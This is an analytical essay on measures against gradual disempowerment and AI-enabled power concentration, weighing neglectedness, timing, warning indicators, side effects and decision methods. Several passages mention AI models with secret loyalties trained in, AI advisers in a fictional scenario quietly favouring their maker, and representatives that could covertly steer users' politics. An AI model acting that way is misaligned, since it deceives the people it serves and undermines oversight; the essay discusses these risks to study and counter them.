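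In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) suggests that companies share their best models with trusted bodies such as Congress and auditors, even when public release would be unsafe. Otherwise the people who oversee a government could be using weaker AI than the officials they oversee. She also warns that AI could change society so fast that elections come too rarely to have much influence.

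### How many people work on this?

In his history of the search for pressing problems, Todd puts American welfare spending alone at $1.7 trillion a year. By contrast, Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people, at a handful of organisations, working on extreme power concentration driven by AI, and even fewer worked on it full time. As of September 2025, the only public grant round she knew of was a $4 million programme, though more money was available privately.

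The welfare budget is 425,000 times as large as that grant programme, but this ratio greatly overstates the difference in neglectedness. Welfare spending mostly pays for benefits, while the grants pay people to develop and promote new policies. A fairer comparison would count the staff of tax campaigns, unions, parties and research institutes, who surely still number far more than a few dozen.

Hadshar's figures also cover only power concentration. For gradual disempowerment, 80,000 Hours names four organisations where people might do relevant research: the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, Forethought Research, Coefficient Giving and Rethink Priorities.

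More funding became available in 2026. Longview Philanthropy expected its typical grants to start at $100,000 to $2 million a year, so two at the top of that range would match the $4 million programme. It also offered to fund people moving into the field. OpenAI had received more than 400 responses to its policy paper by June and set up research grants of up to $100,000. The field is probably less neglected than when Greenblatt wrote in May 2025, but it is still small.

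Longview Philanthropy's criteria partly support Greenblatt. Longview seeks work on concentration of power through AI and discourages proposals about existing inequalities. It also excludes partisan projects and attempts to influence elections. Yet its priorities include new systems of taxation and redistribution for a state funded by AI income, and Greenblatt's one-line verdict does not distinguish such work from general advocacy. Chan and colleagues add that policy discussions about AI seldom consider whether people choose to leave work.

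Greenblatt is therefore probably right about a volunteer who joins a large campaign for higher taxes on the rich. His argument is weaker for a tax lawyer who studies how an automated company could hide its profits, or a legislative aide who drafts rules for keeping AI agents' records. Few people do that work, and general campaigns may not lead to it.

A small field can still be a bad one to enter. Hadshar says that so few people have tried to counter AI-driven power concentration that nobody yet knows what works. She advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, because badly executed plans could backfire. She makes an exception for people well placed to help, who could include the tax lawyer and the aide.

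## Timing: what must be done early and what can wait

Even a neglected measure may be better left until later, when people will know more or have AI labour to help with it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests deferring work on the whole problem.

He contrasts gradual disempowerment with AI takeover and coups. By the time either of those dangers is obvious, powerful AI systems or people will be pushing hard to bring it about, and resistance may fail. Gradual disempowerment would take longer, so people could watch it happen and respond much more effectively than they could today. They could also use powerful AI to help, unless it was severely misaligned. If everyone stood to lose everything, they would have a very strong incentive to stop it.

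### Waiting for cheaper research

The 2026 essay *Which questions can’t we punt?* makes a more general case for deferral. It concerns strategy research, meaning work on what people should do as AI advances. Researchers have more open questions than they can answer, and AI should eventually make the work far easier. The essay therefore recommends concentrating on decisions that people will face before research capacity reaches 100 times today's level, or in the month or two afterward, before the new capacity produces results. Its rough guess is that capacity will reach that level in five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years.

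On this view, lawyers should mostly stop designing legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents, because the work will be easier later and the world may not turn out as they assume. The essay still favours a low-effort first attempt at many deferred questions, in case the expected help does not come.

To calculate how much later help discounts work done now, assume logarithmic returns, so that the value of an extra hour is inversely proportional to the total work on the question. If AI later multiplies that total by k, an hour today is worth only 1/k as much as it would otherwise have been. Suppose this happens in a fraction p of possible futures, and no extra work arrives in the others. Taking the value of an hour without later help as 1, its expected value is:

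(1 − p) × 1 + p × (1/k) = 1 − p(1 − 1/k)

One reader of the essay raised the case where p is 50% and k is 100. The value is then 0.505, so the prospect of AI help roughly halves the value of working now. If p rises to 90%, the value falls to 0.109. Once k is large, its exact size hardly matters. With p at 50%, raising k from 100 to a million lowers the value only from 0.505 to 0.5.

The reader concluded that timing should influence the choice of topic but should not rule topics out. The best project on a distant question is often more than twice as good as the best project on a near one, so it can still rank first after its value is halved. Topics that can wait should also get a fair share of the total effort. Suppose two questions are equally important, and there is a 50% chance that AI will take over work on the second. With 150 researchers, the best split is about 100 on the first and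 50 on the second. Even if the chance is 90%, about 11 researchers out of 110 should work on the second, which is much more than a quick first attempt would need.

The reader also doubted that p often exceeds 90%. An AI company might not share its research tools, AI might become good at engineering long before it is good at philosophy, or people might need the answers early so that others have time to absorb them. A reply defending the essay argued that someone living before the industrial revolution could safely have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space before anyone reached the moon. But reaching the moon required much of that capacity, whereas people can lose their political influence without anyone having researched how to keep it.

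Another reader pointed out that this reasoning applies best to pure thinking. Suppose an electoral reform takes six months to draft and three and a half years to get through a legislature and an election. An AI that drafted it overnight would only cut the total from four years to three and a half. Passing laws and building coalitions involve similar delays, so people who put them off until AI can help may run out of time.

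### When it is too late to act

Davidson's argument depends on people still being able to act once they understand the problem. A loss can be permanent even if it is slow and visible. For example, linguists can count a dying language's remaining speakers every year, but after the last one dies they cannot recover whatever nobody recorded.

To include this danger in the discount, let q be the chance that people will still have enough influence to use the later research. That research then replaces today's work in only a fraction pq of futures, so the value of working now becomes 1 − pq(1 − 1/k). With p at 90% and k at 100, the value is 0.109 if people are certain to keep their influence, but about 0.55 if q is 50%. A 50% risk of losing influence therefore makes work today about five times as valuable, provided people use its results while they still can.

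In Davidson's worst-case story, which he thinks is unlikely, people fail to respond to a problem that researchers have already documented. The leaders don't expect to die, so they have only weak selfish reasons to stop the process. Most other people ignore rigorous studies showing that their AI systems are less truthful than the alternatives.

Some measures also depend on conditions that will not last. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, agreements to share power and reforms of slow institutions are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress accelerates sharply. For example, two rival countries might agree to share control of advanced AI while neither knows which will build it first, but a country that is clearly ahead has much less reason to sign.

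*Which questions can’t we punt?* generally favours deferral, but it puts much of the work on gradual disempowerment among the things to do now. It argues that people cannot wait to see which of society's checks and balances fail, and must "predict and patch ahead of time". For example, a legislature can limit what a tax agency does by limiting how many people it employs. If AI systems take over the inspections, the agency can audit every citizen with the same staff, and the hiring limit no longer restrains it. The legislature would do better to limit the number or kind of audits before that happens, while the agency still needs its approval to grow.

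Institutions could also lose the skill to object. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models an institution's capacity to contest and change what AI systems recommend:

next year's capacity = this year's × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions left to AI − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

An agency that leaves half its decisions to AI and never uses its capacity to check them loses 13% of that capacity each year, leaving about a quarter after ten years. The agency also delegates more as its staff become less able to judge for themselves, which speeds up the decline. Once capacity falls below some threshold, rebuilding it costs so much that the agency would rather keep relying on AI.

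With Sahoo's central figures, institutions reach the threshold in 15 to 20 years. Slower rates of loss extend this to 40 to 50 years, and faster rates shorten it to 8 to 12. A register in which people can challenge AI decisions only delays reaching the threshold, because someone with expertise still has to make and judge the challenges. Sahoo proposes budgets for long-term work that governments cannot divert during a crisis, and a rule that people must deliberate on some major decisions even if this is slower.

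The dates are not reliable forecasts, because the equation has no term for hiring or retraining and so capacity can only fall. Sahoo's historical evidence also contains an obvious error, putting American spending on prevention in 2007 at $150 billion, or about 86% of the federal budget, when it would have been closer to 5%. The basic mechanism is still plausible and gives a practical reason to start early. An agency that still has a few experienced reviewers can have them train others, which is impossible once it has dismissed them all.

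### Faster progress and takeoff speed

The time available depends partly on takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Nobody can measure this in advance, but recent progress is some evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

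The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's overall range is 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, though it is very unsure of that figure, and none to faster growth in computing power.

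These figures describe one company. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so other work may have improved less. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

Faster AI progress lets researchers leave more work to AI, but it can force reformers to start before AI can help them. Suppose AI will be able to do good strategy research in four years, people will lose the power to win new protections in eight, and a reform takes three years to pass. Reformers can then wait until year five to start, a year after AI research becomes available. If AI progresses twice as fast, the research arrives in two years and the deadline in four, but the reform still takes three. Reformers must then start within a year, before the AI research is available.

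In a comment on *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Laine describes two benefits of having more time. First, society becomes more aware and has longer to work out which policies to support. He thinks this benefit shrinks very quickly as takeoff speeds up. Second, people can gain more power before the most extreme changes begin. A faster takeoff reduces this benefit less, because people could still enter the next period in a stronger position if AI lets them achieve huge things in the last year of human labour.

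| Work | If takeoff is slow | If takeoff is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Research on distant questions | People must do more of it themselves | AI can take over more of it soon |
| Power-sharing agreements and institutional reform | Some can start later | Most must start now |
| Making people more productive | People have years to use the gains | They have less time but may achieve more in it |
| Public awareness | Opinion has time to change the law | Opinion may change too late |
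| Warning indicators | A warning leaves time to design a response | A warning helps only if a response is ready |

Companies and governments can also influence how fast AI improves. In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. A slowdown would help reformers most, since their work takes about the same time however fast AI improves.

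### Public awareness

Greenblatt ranks societal awareness third among his measures, partly because it could lead people to negotiate while they still have power. But he thinks takeoff may be fast enough to make awareness less useful. He considers it particularly valuable if takeoff is slower, as many people worried about gradual disempowerment expect.

By his own reasoning, awareness probably looks worse now than when he wrote in May 2025. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is well above that range.

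METR's work also shows why the public may learn of changes late. Anthropic's newest models were unreleased. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration became clear only when the internal models were included. Greenblatt's proposal to release models more often would shorten this delay, but outside inspectors can report on a model months before its release.

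Inspection also carries a risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. If he is right about the danger, publishing everything would leave the public better informed but with less time to act. METR largely published the overall rate of progress and withheld the methods, which seems a reasonable compromise, though readers then have to trust METR's judgement.

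People also need to act on what they learn. A comment in the discussion *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* compares the problem to climate change, where scientists agree on the danger but governments have done too little. The local votes against data centres in November 2026 are more hopeful, but those voters had a specific complaint and a measure on the ballot. A campaign with only a few years should probably ask for something equally specific, such as a right to have a person review an AI decision about benefits.

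*Which questions can't we punt?* suggests another reason to begin early. Coalitions formed now could last well into the period of advanced AI, because people may not quickly start following AI advice on strategy. A union that learns to negotiate over automation in 2027 could still use that experience ten years later, if its members still have bargaining power.

### Warning indicators

People can respond to the problem as it emerges only if they have some way to see it emerging. In *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, Douglas says that of the projects he isn't working on, indicators is the one he most wishes he could do himself. He asks which features of the world to track, how to measure and forecast them, how to combine them into a representative set, and how to account for things that matter but are hard to measure.

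Sahoo proposes five signs that people are losing the capacity to govern:

- AI systems reach decisions ever faster than people do.
- Policy experts leave jobs in long-term prevention sooner than before.
- Institutions can no longer coordinate without AI.
- People challenge AI recommendations less often, even though they formally can.
- Policy moves towards aims that no group of citizens has endorsed.

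Most of these signs are ambiguous on their own. If the staff at a benefits office challenged 200 of an AI system's recommendations a year and now challenge 50, the system may be making fewer mistakes, or the staff may have stopped looking for them. The office could find out by planting 20 wrong recommendations each year and counting how many the staff catch. If they catch 18 in the first year and 6 in the fifth, they are losing the ability to check the system, however good its other recommendations are.

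Measuring how well officials catch errors cannot wait, because nobody in 2031 will be able to test how well they did it in 2026. A few offices could start collecting the data now at little cost, even if researchers have not yet agreed on what it means. Better AI can analyse the data later, but only if someone has kept it.

A recent case shows how hard it can be to tell when a warning level has been reached. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thinks the models may plausibly have crossed the threshold by then, and it found that the public version of the company's report understated the acceleration, according to KSL. Even with unusually good access, researchers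 at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. Indicators of human influence over a whole society would be much vaguer than an index of benchmark scores.

The body that does the measuring may also prefer a particular result. Douglas notes that governments could gain from reducing human influence, so an independent auditor should probably run tests such as the one with planted errors. He also warns about targets that people can meet without solving the problem. If a law required officials to override 5% of AI recommendations, they could override the least important 5%.

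Indicators are more useful when the response is decided in advance. For example, a law could require an office whose officials catch fewer than 80% of planted errors to hire and train reviewers before it gives AI any more decisions. Douglas expects this kind of red tape to be "basically doomed in the long term" but crucial in the short term. If he is right, legislators should write such rules now, because the rules will help most in the next few years.

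### Research on aligning whole societies

Greenblatt would leave research on "civilizational alignment" to AI representatives. He thinks they could also coordinate funding for it from the many people they serve.

Douglas agrees that the full problem is extremely hard and probably has to wait for early, aligned forms of human-level AI, but he thinks it "can't hurt to try in advance". He says the problem is hard because a society and its members influence each other. Giving citizens more control over the state is not enough, because the state and the culture shape what citizens want. A healthy democracy needs courts, a constitution, and citizens who want to keep them.

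Douglas hopes for a theory that describes such relationships precisely. It might extend game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to agents made up of other agents, such as a state made up of ministries, which are themselves made up of people. One test would be whether the theory could explain why the United States Constitution does not lead to centralised power. Researchers can also begin with experiments, because they can now simulate hundreds of AI agents and watch how ideas spread among them or how groups escape from bad habits. Douglas suggests building tools that make such simulations very easy to run.

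The discount seems to favour Greenblatt. If there is a 90% chance that AI will later do 100 times as much of this research and that people will be able to use it, work today keeps only about 11% of its value. But that chance may be lower for this subject than for most, because METR measured faster progress on well-specified tasks, and a theory of society is far from well specified. Laine doubts that AI that is good at raising benchmark scores would do genuine work on these questions. He also wants very good AI representatives, carefully aligned to individual people, before anyone hands the subject to AI.

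Some of the work may also be hard to speed up. *Which questions can't we punt?* recommends starting now on how beings of vastly different sizes and abilities can live together in healthy ways, even though the answers may not matter until much later. The question is close to Douglas's, and it may need new theory that takes a long time to develop because each step depends on the one before. Having many AI researchers work in parallel would not remove that delay. The essay also suggests that AI may learn to do research with existing concepts before it can invent good new ones. If so, clearer concepts from human researchers would make the later AI work more useful.

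One reader was sceptical because foundational research is slow and its quality is hard to judge. That is a strong objection to a large programme, since funders could spend years without learning whether it was succeeding. It is a weaker objection to a small one, because a few researchers who had worked on the problem themselves would be better able to judge an AI system's answer, much as employers find it easier to hire for work they know how to do.

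## Side effects and a comparison of the measures

The leverage formula counts only how much a measure would reduce gradual disempowerment. A measure can also make other dangers better or worse, and a campaign for it can do harm even if it fails. An estimate can include both:

net benefit = p × (s × V + side effects of success) + effects of trying

As before, p is the added chance of success and s × V is the payoff. The other two terms can be positive or negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure would avert 10 units of harm, its side effects would do 4 units of harm, and a campaign raises its chance of success by 10 percentage points. The expected benefit is 0.1 × (10 − 4) = 0.6 units. If the campaign itself does 0.5 units of harm, perhaps by alarming people who then organise against it, the expected benefit falls to 0.1. This harm matters most for measures that are unlikely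 to succeed, because it occurs whether or not the campaign works.

### A single national laboratory

Douglas guesses that his proposal to put all of a country's advanced AI development in one nationalised laboratory would probably reduce racing, and therefore the risk from misaligned AI. It would also make misuse less likely. But it might make a coup more likely, leave society less prepared, and reduce citizens' influence over the state even without a coup.

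A laboratory with no domestic rivals can delay a model for more safety tests without losing customers, and it can keep dangerous abilities away from the public. For the same reasons, whoever commands it commands most of the country's AI labour, while hospitals, banks and local councils get less practice in defending themselves with advanced AI. The figures below are invented:

| Expected loss | Several companies | One national laboratory |
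|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 10 | 7 |
| Misuse | 4 | 2 |
| Coup | 3 | 6 |
| Citizens lose influence to the state | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 21 | 22 |

On these figures the laboratory is slightly worse. Someone who puts the initial loss from misaligned AI at 20, and expects the same 30% fall, gets a total loss of 31 without the laboratory and 29 with it, and should prefer the laboratory. The two options break even when the initial loss from misaligned AI is about 13. Considering only one risk can give the wrong answer, because the laboratory reduces the loss from misalignment but increases the loss from the last risk.

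The benefit from less racing may also be smaller than it looks, because a national laboratory does not end competition with other countries. In a fictional scenario by Hadshar, fear of China leads the US government to put all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. The leading company takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers, which quietly favour the company. It then proposes a merger that would control 60% of the computing power behind American AI. Citizens' own AI advisers run on models made by the merging companies, and they argue for the merger when asked about it. AI representatives would be little help here, because everyone depends on the same two suppliers.

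Hadshar accepts that concentrated control could reduce racing, war between great powers and misuse. But she argues that the struggle to gain that control could make powerful people take bigger risks, since they would have so much to lose. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, adds that a single leading project leaves no backup if it goes wrong.

Milder measures might reduce racing with fewer side effects. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought that pragmatic measures would cut the five-year chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics from 17% to 7%, but only from 18% to 11% for power centralisation. If they are right, racing is easier to reduce than concentrated power, so it would be unwise to reduce racing in ways that concentrate power further. This evidence is weak because the survey's definition of pragmatic measures is loose.

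### Wide access and misuse

Wider access has the opposite side effects. It spreads power but also gives more people the means to do great harm. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt argues that both mandatory interoperability and AI representatives need safeguards against biological weapons, because he considers mass casualties worse than the problem these measures address. He notes that a sufficiently committed libertarian could accept the deaths.

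Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an access law would avert 2 units of harm from disempowerment but add 3 units of expected harm from engineered pandemics. The law would then cause a net 1 unit of harm. If a screening layer blocked 90% of the added harm, that harm would fall to 0.3 units and the law would prevent a net 1.7 units. The law would break even if the layer blocked a third of the added harm.

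The risk of misuse favours interoperability over open weights, because a company or inspector can screen requests to a hosted model, whereas anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the screen. Todd rejects open-sourcing everything for this reason. But whoever runs the screen also decides who gets access, so a government could use a rule against weapons to cut off its critics. Safety from both misuse and concentrated power therefore depends on how narrow the screening rule is and whether users can appeal.

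Hadshar points out that sharing models widely also lets more of society use AI for defence, if companies can make the models safe enough. For example, a small hospital with a good AI security tool is harder to attack. The pandemic term in the calculation should therefore include the attacks that wider access helps people stop.

### How work on power concentration can backfire

Hadshar describes several ways in which people who try to prevent extreme power concentration could make it worse:

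- They could stir up opposition from those who expect to gain from it.
- They could give power-seekers ideas by publishing details of how a small group might take control.
- They could set off a scramble, in which people seize power because they expect others to do so.
- They could move power from one dangerous place to another. Government oversight makes it harder for an AI company to seize power, but may make it easier for officials.

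The last of these deserves the most attention from people working on gradual disempowerment, because so many of their measures rely on the state. Taxes on AI, licences and public wealth funds all shift money or power from companies to governments. That is a gain if citizens still control the government, but if they are losing that control, it may speed up the loss.

The danger of giving power-seekers ideas is harder to assess. The heads of governments and AI companies have probably thought about the power that advanced AI could bring them, so they would learn little from a general warning. They could learn more from a detailed study of which military systems a plotter would need. Hadshar recommends less adversarial language and work that power-seekers would find hard to use, such as audits and transparency rather than detailed descriptions of how a coup might happen. Douglas sees a similar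 risk in research on aligning whole societies. He thinks a real answer could be destabilising enough to cause a scramble for power, and would prefer the scramble to happen while people still have a decent amount of influence.

### Measures that help with several risks

An alignment audit tests whether a model has hidden aims, which could be its own or a secret loyalty that a chief executive trained into it. The same audit can find either, so Hadshar counts it as protection against both AI takeover and power concentration. She also favours public information about what models can do and how companies use them, and stronger security inside AI companies, which makes it harder to tamper with a model during training.

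Suppose a programme of audits would avert 0.4 units of harm from AI takeover, 0.3 from coups and 0.1 from gradual disempowerment. Its value is 0.8 to someone who cares about all three, but 0.1 to someone ranking measures against gradual disempowerment alone. Greenblatt left such work off his list because it is not specific to gradual disempowerment. This makes the measures easier to compare, but a donor who funded only those on the list could miss a better use of the money.

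Much of gradual disempowerment could happen through models that openly do what their owners ask, and these models would all pass an audit for hidden loyalties. Hadshar also warns that people in authority might remove a safeguard as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

Some useful measures conflict with each other. Todd wants AI companies to secure their models against theft, but the stronger form of Greenblatt's interoperability plan would send the model weights to several outside firms. Better security at those firms could reduce the conflict, but it would raise the cost of the plan.

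### Gradual disempowerment among global problems

In June 2025, 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list of global problems and put gradual disempowerment among its "emerging priorities". *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* describes the emerging issues as more speculative but possibly critical as AI develops. A later 80,000 Hours guide, *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, calls loss of control of AI, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics "nearly tied" at the top. Gradual disempowerment is still in the emerging group.

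The reasons concern knowledge more than size. 80,000 Hours' profile of gradual disempowerment says that its authors are very unsure how likely the various scenarios are, and that they find it hard to separate them from misaligned AI and from questions about the moral status of digital minds. The profile also lists four reasons to give the problem less priority:

- Advanced AI might help people solve it, if they avoid the other risks.
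- Obedient AI systems may be unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe.
- There may be no good solutions.
- A future without human control might be about as good as one with it.

Some of the same doubts apply to power concentration, but Hadshar can name technical measures against it that already look practical. This is probably the most important difference for someone choosing a job.

The order is not strong evidence by itself. 80,000 Hours writes that it is "pretty sure" the exact order is wrong in some ways. In a post titled *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a staff member explained that their own views had an outsized influence on such lists and that previous lists served as the starting point. The organisation had two research staff at the time. It consults outside specialists, but the list is best read as the considered opinion of a few people.

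The two problems also overlap. If workers lose their economic value and a few owners keep control, one person might call the result power concentration and another an early stage of gradual disempowerment. Work on audits, transparency or who commands an AI workforce could reduce both, so someone who switches to the higher-ranked problem may not need to change jobs.

### The measures side by side

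The table attributes each rough judgement to the authors who hold it. A dash means that none of them gives a clear view. "Benefit" means the share of the problem that a measure would solve if it succeeded.

| Measure | Leverage | Benefit | Achievability | Neglectedness | Timing | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory interoperability | High (Greenblatt) | — | Better than open weights (Greenblatt) | — | — | Misuse unless screened (Greenblatt) |
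| AI representatives | High (Greenblatt) | High (Greenblatt); modest (Kulveit) | — | — | Early (Greenblatt) | Misuse unless screened (Greenblatt) |
| Public awareness | High (Greenblatt) | — | — | — | Early, and best if takeoff is slow (Greenblatt) | May give power-seekers ideas (Hadshar) |
| Tools that keep workers useful | Low (Greenblatt) | High (Drago and Laine); low (Greenblatt) | — | High (Douglas); low (Greenblatt) | Early (Douglas) | Faster AI progress (Greenblatt) |
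| Compulsory open weights | Low (Greenblatt) | — | Low (Greenblatt) | — | — | Serious misuse (Greenblatt, Todd) |
| Redistribution and democracy | Low for now (Greenblatt) | — | — | — | Early for slow institutions (Forethought) | More dependence on the state (Kulveit) |
| Coordination tools | Low for now (Greenblatt) | — | Low for now (Greenblatt) | — | Early (Laine) | — |
| Limits on the most capable AI | — | Low unless the cap is strict (Aguirre) | Low without political will (Aguirre) | — | — | Lost benefits from AI (Kulveit) |
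| Indicators | — | — | — | — | Early (Douglas) | Few (Douglas) |
| Aligning whole societies | Low (Greenblatt) | High (Douglas) | Low (Greenblatt, Douglas) | — | Later (Greenblatt); a first attempt now (Douglas) | Possible scramble for power (Douglas) |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | — | — | High (Hadshar) | High (Hadshar) | — | Less risk of AI takeover (Hadshar) |

More than half of these judgements come from one quick post by Greenblatt. Hadshar was writing about power concentration, so her views may not fully apply to gradual disempowerment. The neglectedness column is blank for nine of the 11 measures, partly because authors usually count the people working on a whole problem rather than on one measure.

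Converting the ratings to points and adding them would be a mistake, because expected benefit is payoff multiplied by the chance of success, and a very low value for either can make it small even when the total score is respectable. Suppose "high" is worth 3 points, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. A treaty with a high payoff and low achievability gets 4 points, and so does a disclosure rule that is medium on both. But if the treaty has a 1% chance of averting 40 units of harm and the rule has a 30% chance of averting 10, their expected benefits are 0.4 and 3 units.

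### What expert surveys have ranked

Structured surveys could fill some of the gaps, but the recent ones mostly concern other risks. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, report a three-round RAND survey of 24 US-based experts, conducted in January and February 2025. The experts judged the desirability and feasibility of 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. They preferred voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, and considered mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. They became more sceptical about the feasibility of most options over the rounds, and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

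Hadshar's optimism about audits concerned a technical method that a company could adopt tomorrow, while the RAND experts were judging a legal duty, so their views don't necessarily conflict. The experts also answered before the political changes of 2026, and state legislators have since passed some of the stricter kinds of rule. More importantly, the experts were considering catastrophes such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A company has some reason to follow a voluntary standard that prevents a disaster it would be blamed for, but much less reason to follow one that stops it from profitably replacing its staff.

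*Expert Survey* (2025) ranks areas of research on AI reliability and security rather than laws. It scores each area by multiplying importance by tractability, with a maximum of 25. Forecasting AI capabilities ranked first, and six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. Research on interactions among many AI systems also scored well, which is mildly encouraging for Douglas's proposed simulations of AI societies. The experts considered eight areas highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. The score doesn't account for how neglected an area is.

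Saeri and colleagues asked a much larger panel about risks, but not about which measures would work, what they would cost or what side effects they might have. They suggest a separate study of effectiveness and tractability. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) proposes comparing policies by combining evaluations by the public or other participants, expert estimates of cost, and a language model's assessment of how much harm people would think each policy prevents. This method could screen a long list cheaply, but perceived harm reduction may differ from actual harm reduction, especially for a slow process that few people have noticed.

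### Four assumptions that change the order

The table below shows how the order would probably shift if each assumption changed by itself. These shifts follow from the authors' reasons, but the authors have not published these rankings.

| Change of assumption | Likely to rise | Likely to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff is fast, not slow | Audits, emergency plans | Public awareness, laws that take years |
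| Alignment is partly solved, not solved | Audits, limits on the most capable AI | AI representatives, open weights |
| Most people lose influence, not everyone | Redistribution, interoperability | Bans on AI ownership |
| Political feasibility is high, not low | Limits, redistribution, interoperability | Voluntary standards |

A fast takeoff would weaken the case for awareness. Audits could then rank above it, because a company can start testing its models without waiting for public opinion or a new law. Todd also recommends agreeing in advance on red lines, which are AI behaviours that would trigger a planned response such as shutting a model down. Such plans matter more when there is no time to write them during the emergency. If takeoff is slow, awareness ranks higher again and tools for workers look better.

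**Alignment.** Greenblatt's case for AI representatives requires that they really serve their users. If alignment is only partly solved, a representative might give good advice on pensions while steering its user's politics without the user noticing. In that case, audits come before representatives, because people need a way to know which advisers to trust. If alignment is solved, authors disagree about how much danger remains. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even then, because people would keep handing power to AI voluntarily. Davidson thinks the most convincing routes to that outcome depend on misalignment. On his view, but not the paper's, solving alignment would greatly reduce the payoff of preventing total human disempowerment.

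The ranking depends partly on whether the concern is that all humans will lose power or only most of them. Greenblatt doubts that all humans would lose power through the loss of their economic value, but finds concentration of power in a smaller group quite plausible. On that assumption, bans on AI ownership do little, while redistribution and interoperability do more because they could spread money and capability beyond that group. The national laboratory's rank changes most. A lab firmly under a few officials' control may look like a solution to someone who fears only that no human will be in charge, but it is part of the problem for someone who fears rule by those officials.

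**Political feasibility.** A shift in public opinion mainly raises the chance of measures that need a law. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 70% of respondents said that a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. For protests, 44% expected the same effect and 35% expected very little. A disaster might suddenly make limits possible, and supporters can prepare for that now. Todd suggests working out how an international slowdown would operate, including how countries would check on one another, so that a plan is ready when there is political support for it. Drafting such a plan could achieve a lot for the effort today, even if campaigning for its immediate adoption would not.

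These changes can also combine. A serious accident could strengthen the case for limits both by making them more politically feasible and by showing that alignment is worse than people thought. A fast takeoff could make limits more necessary but leave no time to agree on them.

### One measure, a portfolio or a robust choice

Someone who cannot settle these assumptions still has to choose. The next figures are invented and show the benefit of a year's work on three measures:

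| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff | Average if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public awareness | 11 | 0 | 5.5 |
| AI representatives | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Audits | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Backing the top measure means choosing awareness, which has the highest average and does the most good in the long run if the probabilities are right. Awareness stays first until the chance of fast takeoff passes 60%. Representatives then lead until about 67%, and audits lead above that. A modest error about takeoff speed could therefore lead someone to spend a whole career on the measure in third place.

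A cautious person might instead compare the measures' worst results and choose audits, which never do worse than 4. Another option is to minimize the largest possible regret, which is the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. That gap could reach 4 for awareness, 7 for audits and 3 for representatives, so representatives come out best. All three methods are reasonable, but they lead to three different choices from the same numbers, so calling a measure "robust" is not very informative unless the writer also names the test it passed.

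If returns are constant, spreading effort over a portfolio lowers the average benefit. Half a year on awareness and half on audits has an average benefit of 4.75, compared with 5.5 for awareness alone, but it raises the worst result from 0 to 2. The case for a portfolio is stronger when each extra person on a measure adds less than the last. If doubling the number of people on awareness halves the next person's average benefit to 2.75, that person should work on AI representatives instead, even if nobody minds taking risks.

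80,000 Hours gives this as one reason to spread people across problems. Another is the value of information, since a few people who try a neglected measure may discover that it works, and others can then join them. It advises each person to fill one of the largest gaps in the "world portfolio", the best division of everyone's effort. Donors and governments can divide their budgets much more easily than an individual can divide a career. An individual may also do 100 times as much good in a job that suits them, so personal skills can outweigh most of the differences in the table.

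A portfolio can also spread money too thinly. If each law needs a large campaign to pass, ten campaigns with a tenth of the money each may all fail. The measures in a portfolio may also conflict, for example if one grant helps companies lock down their models and another pays to distribute them.

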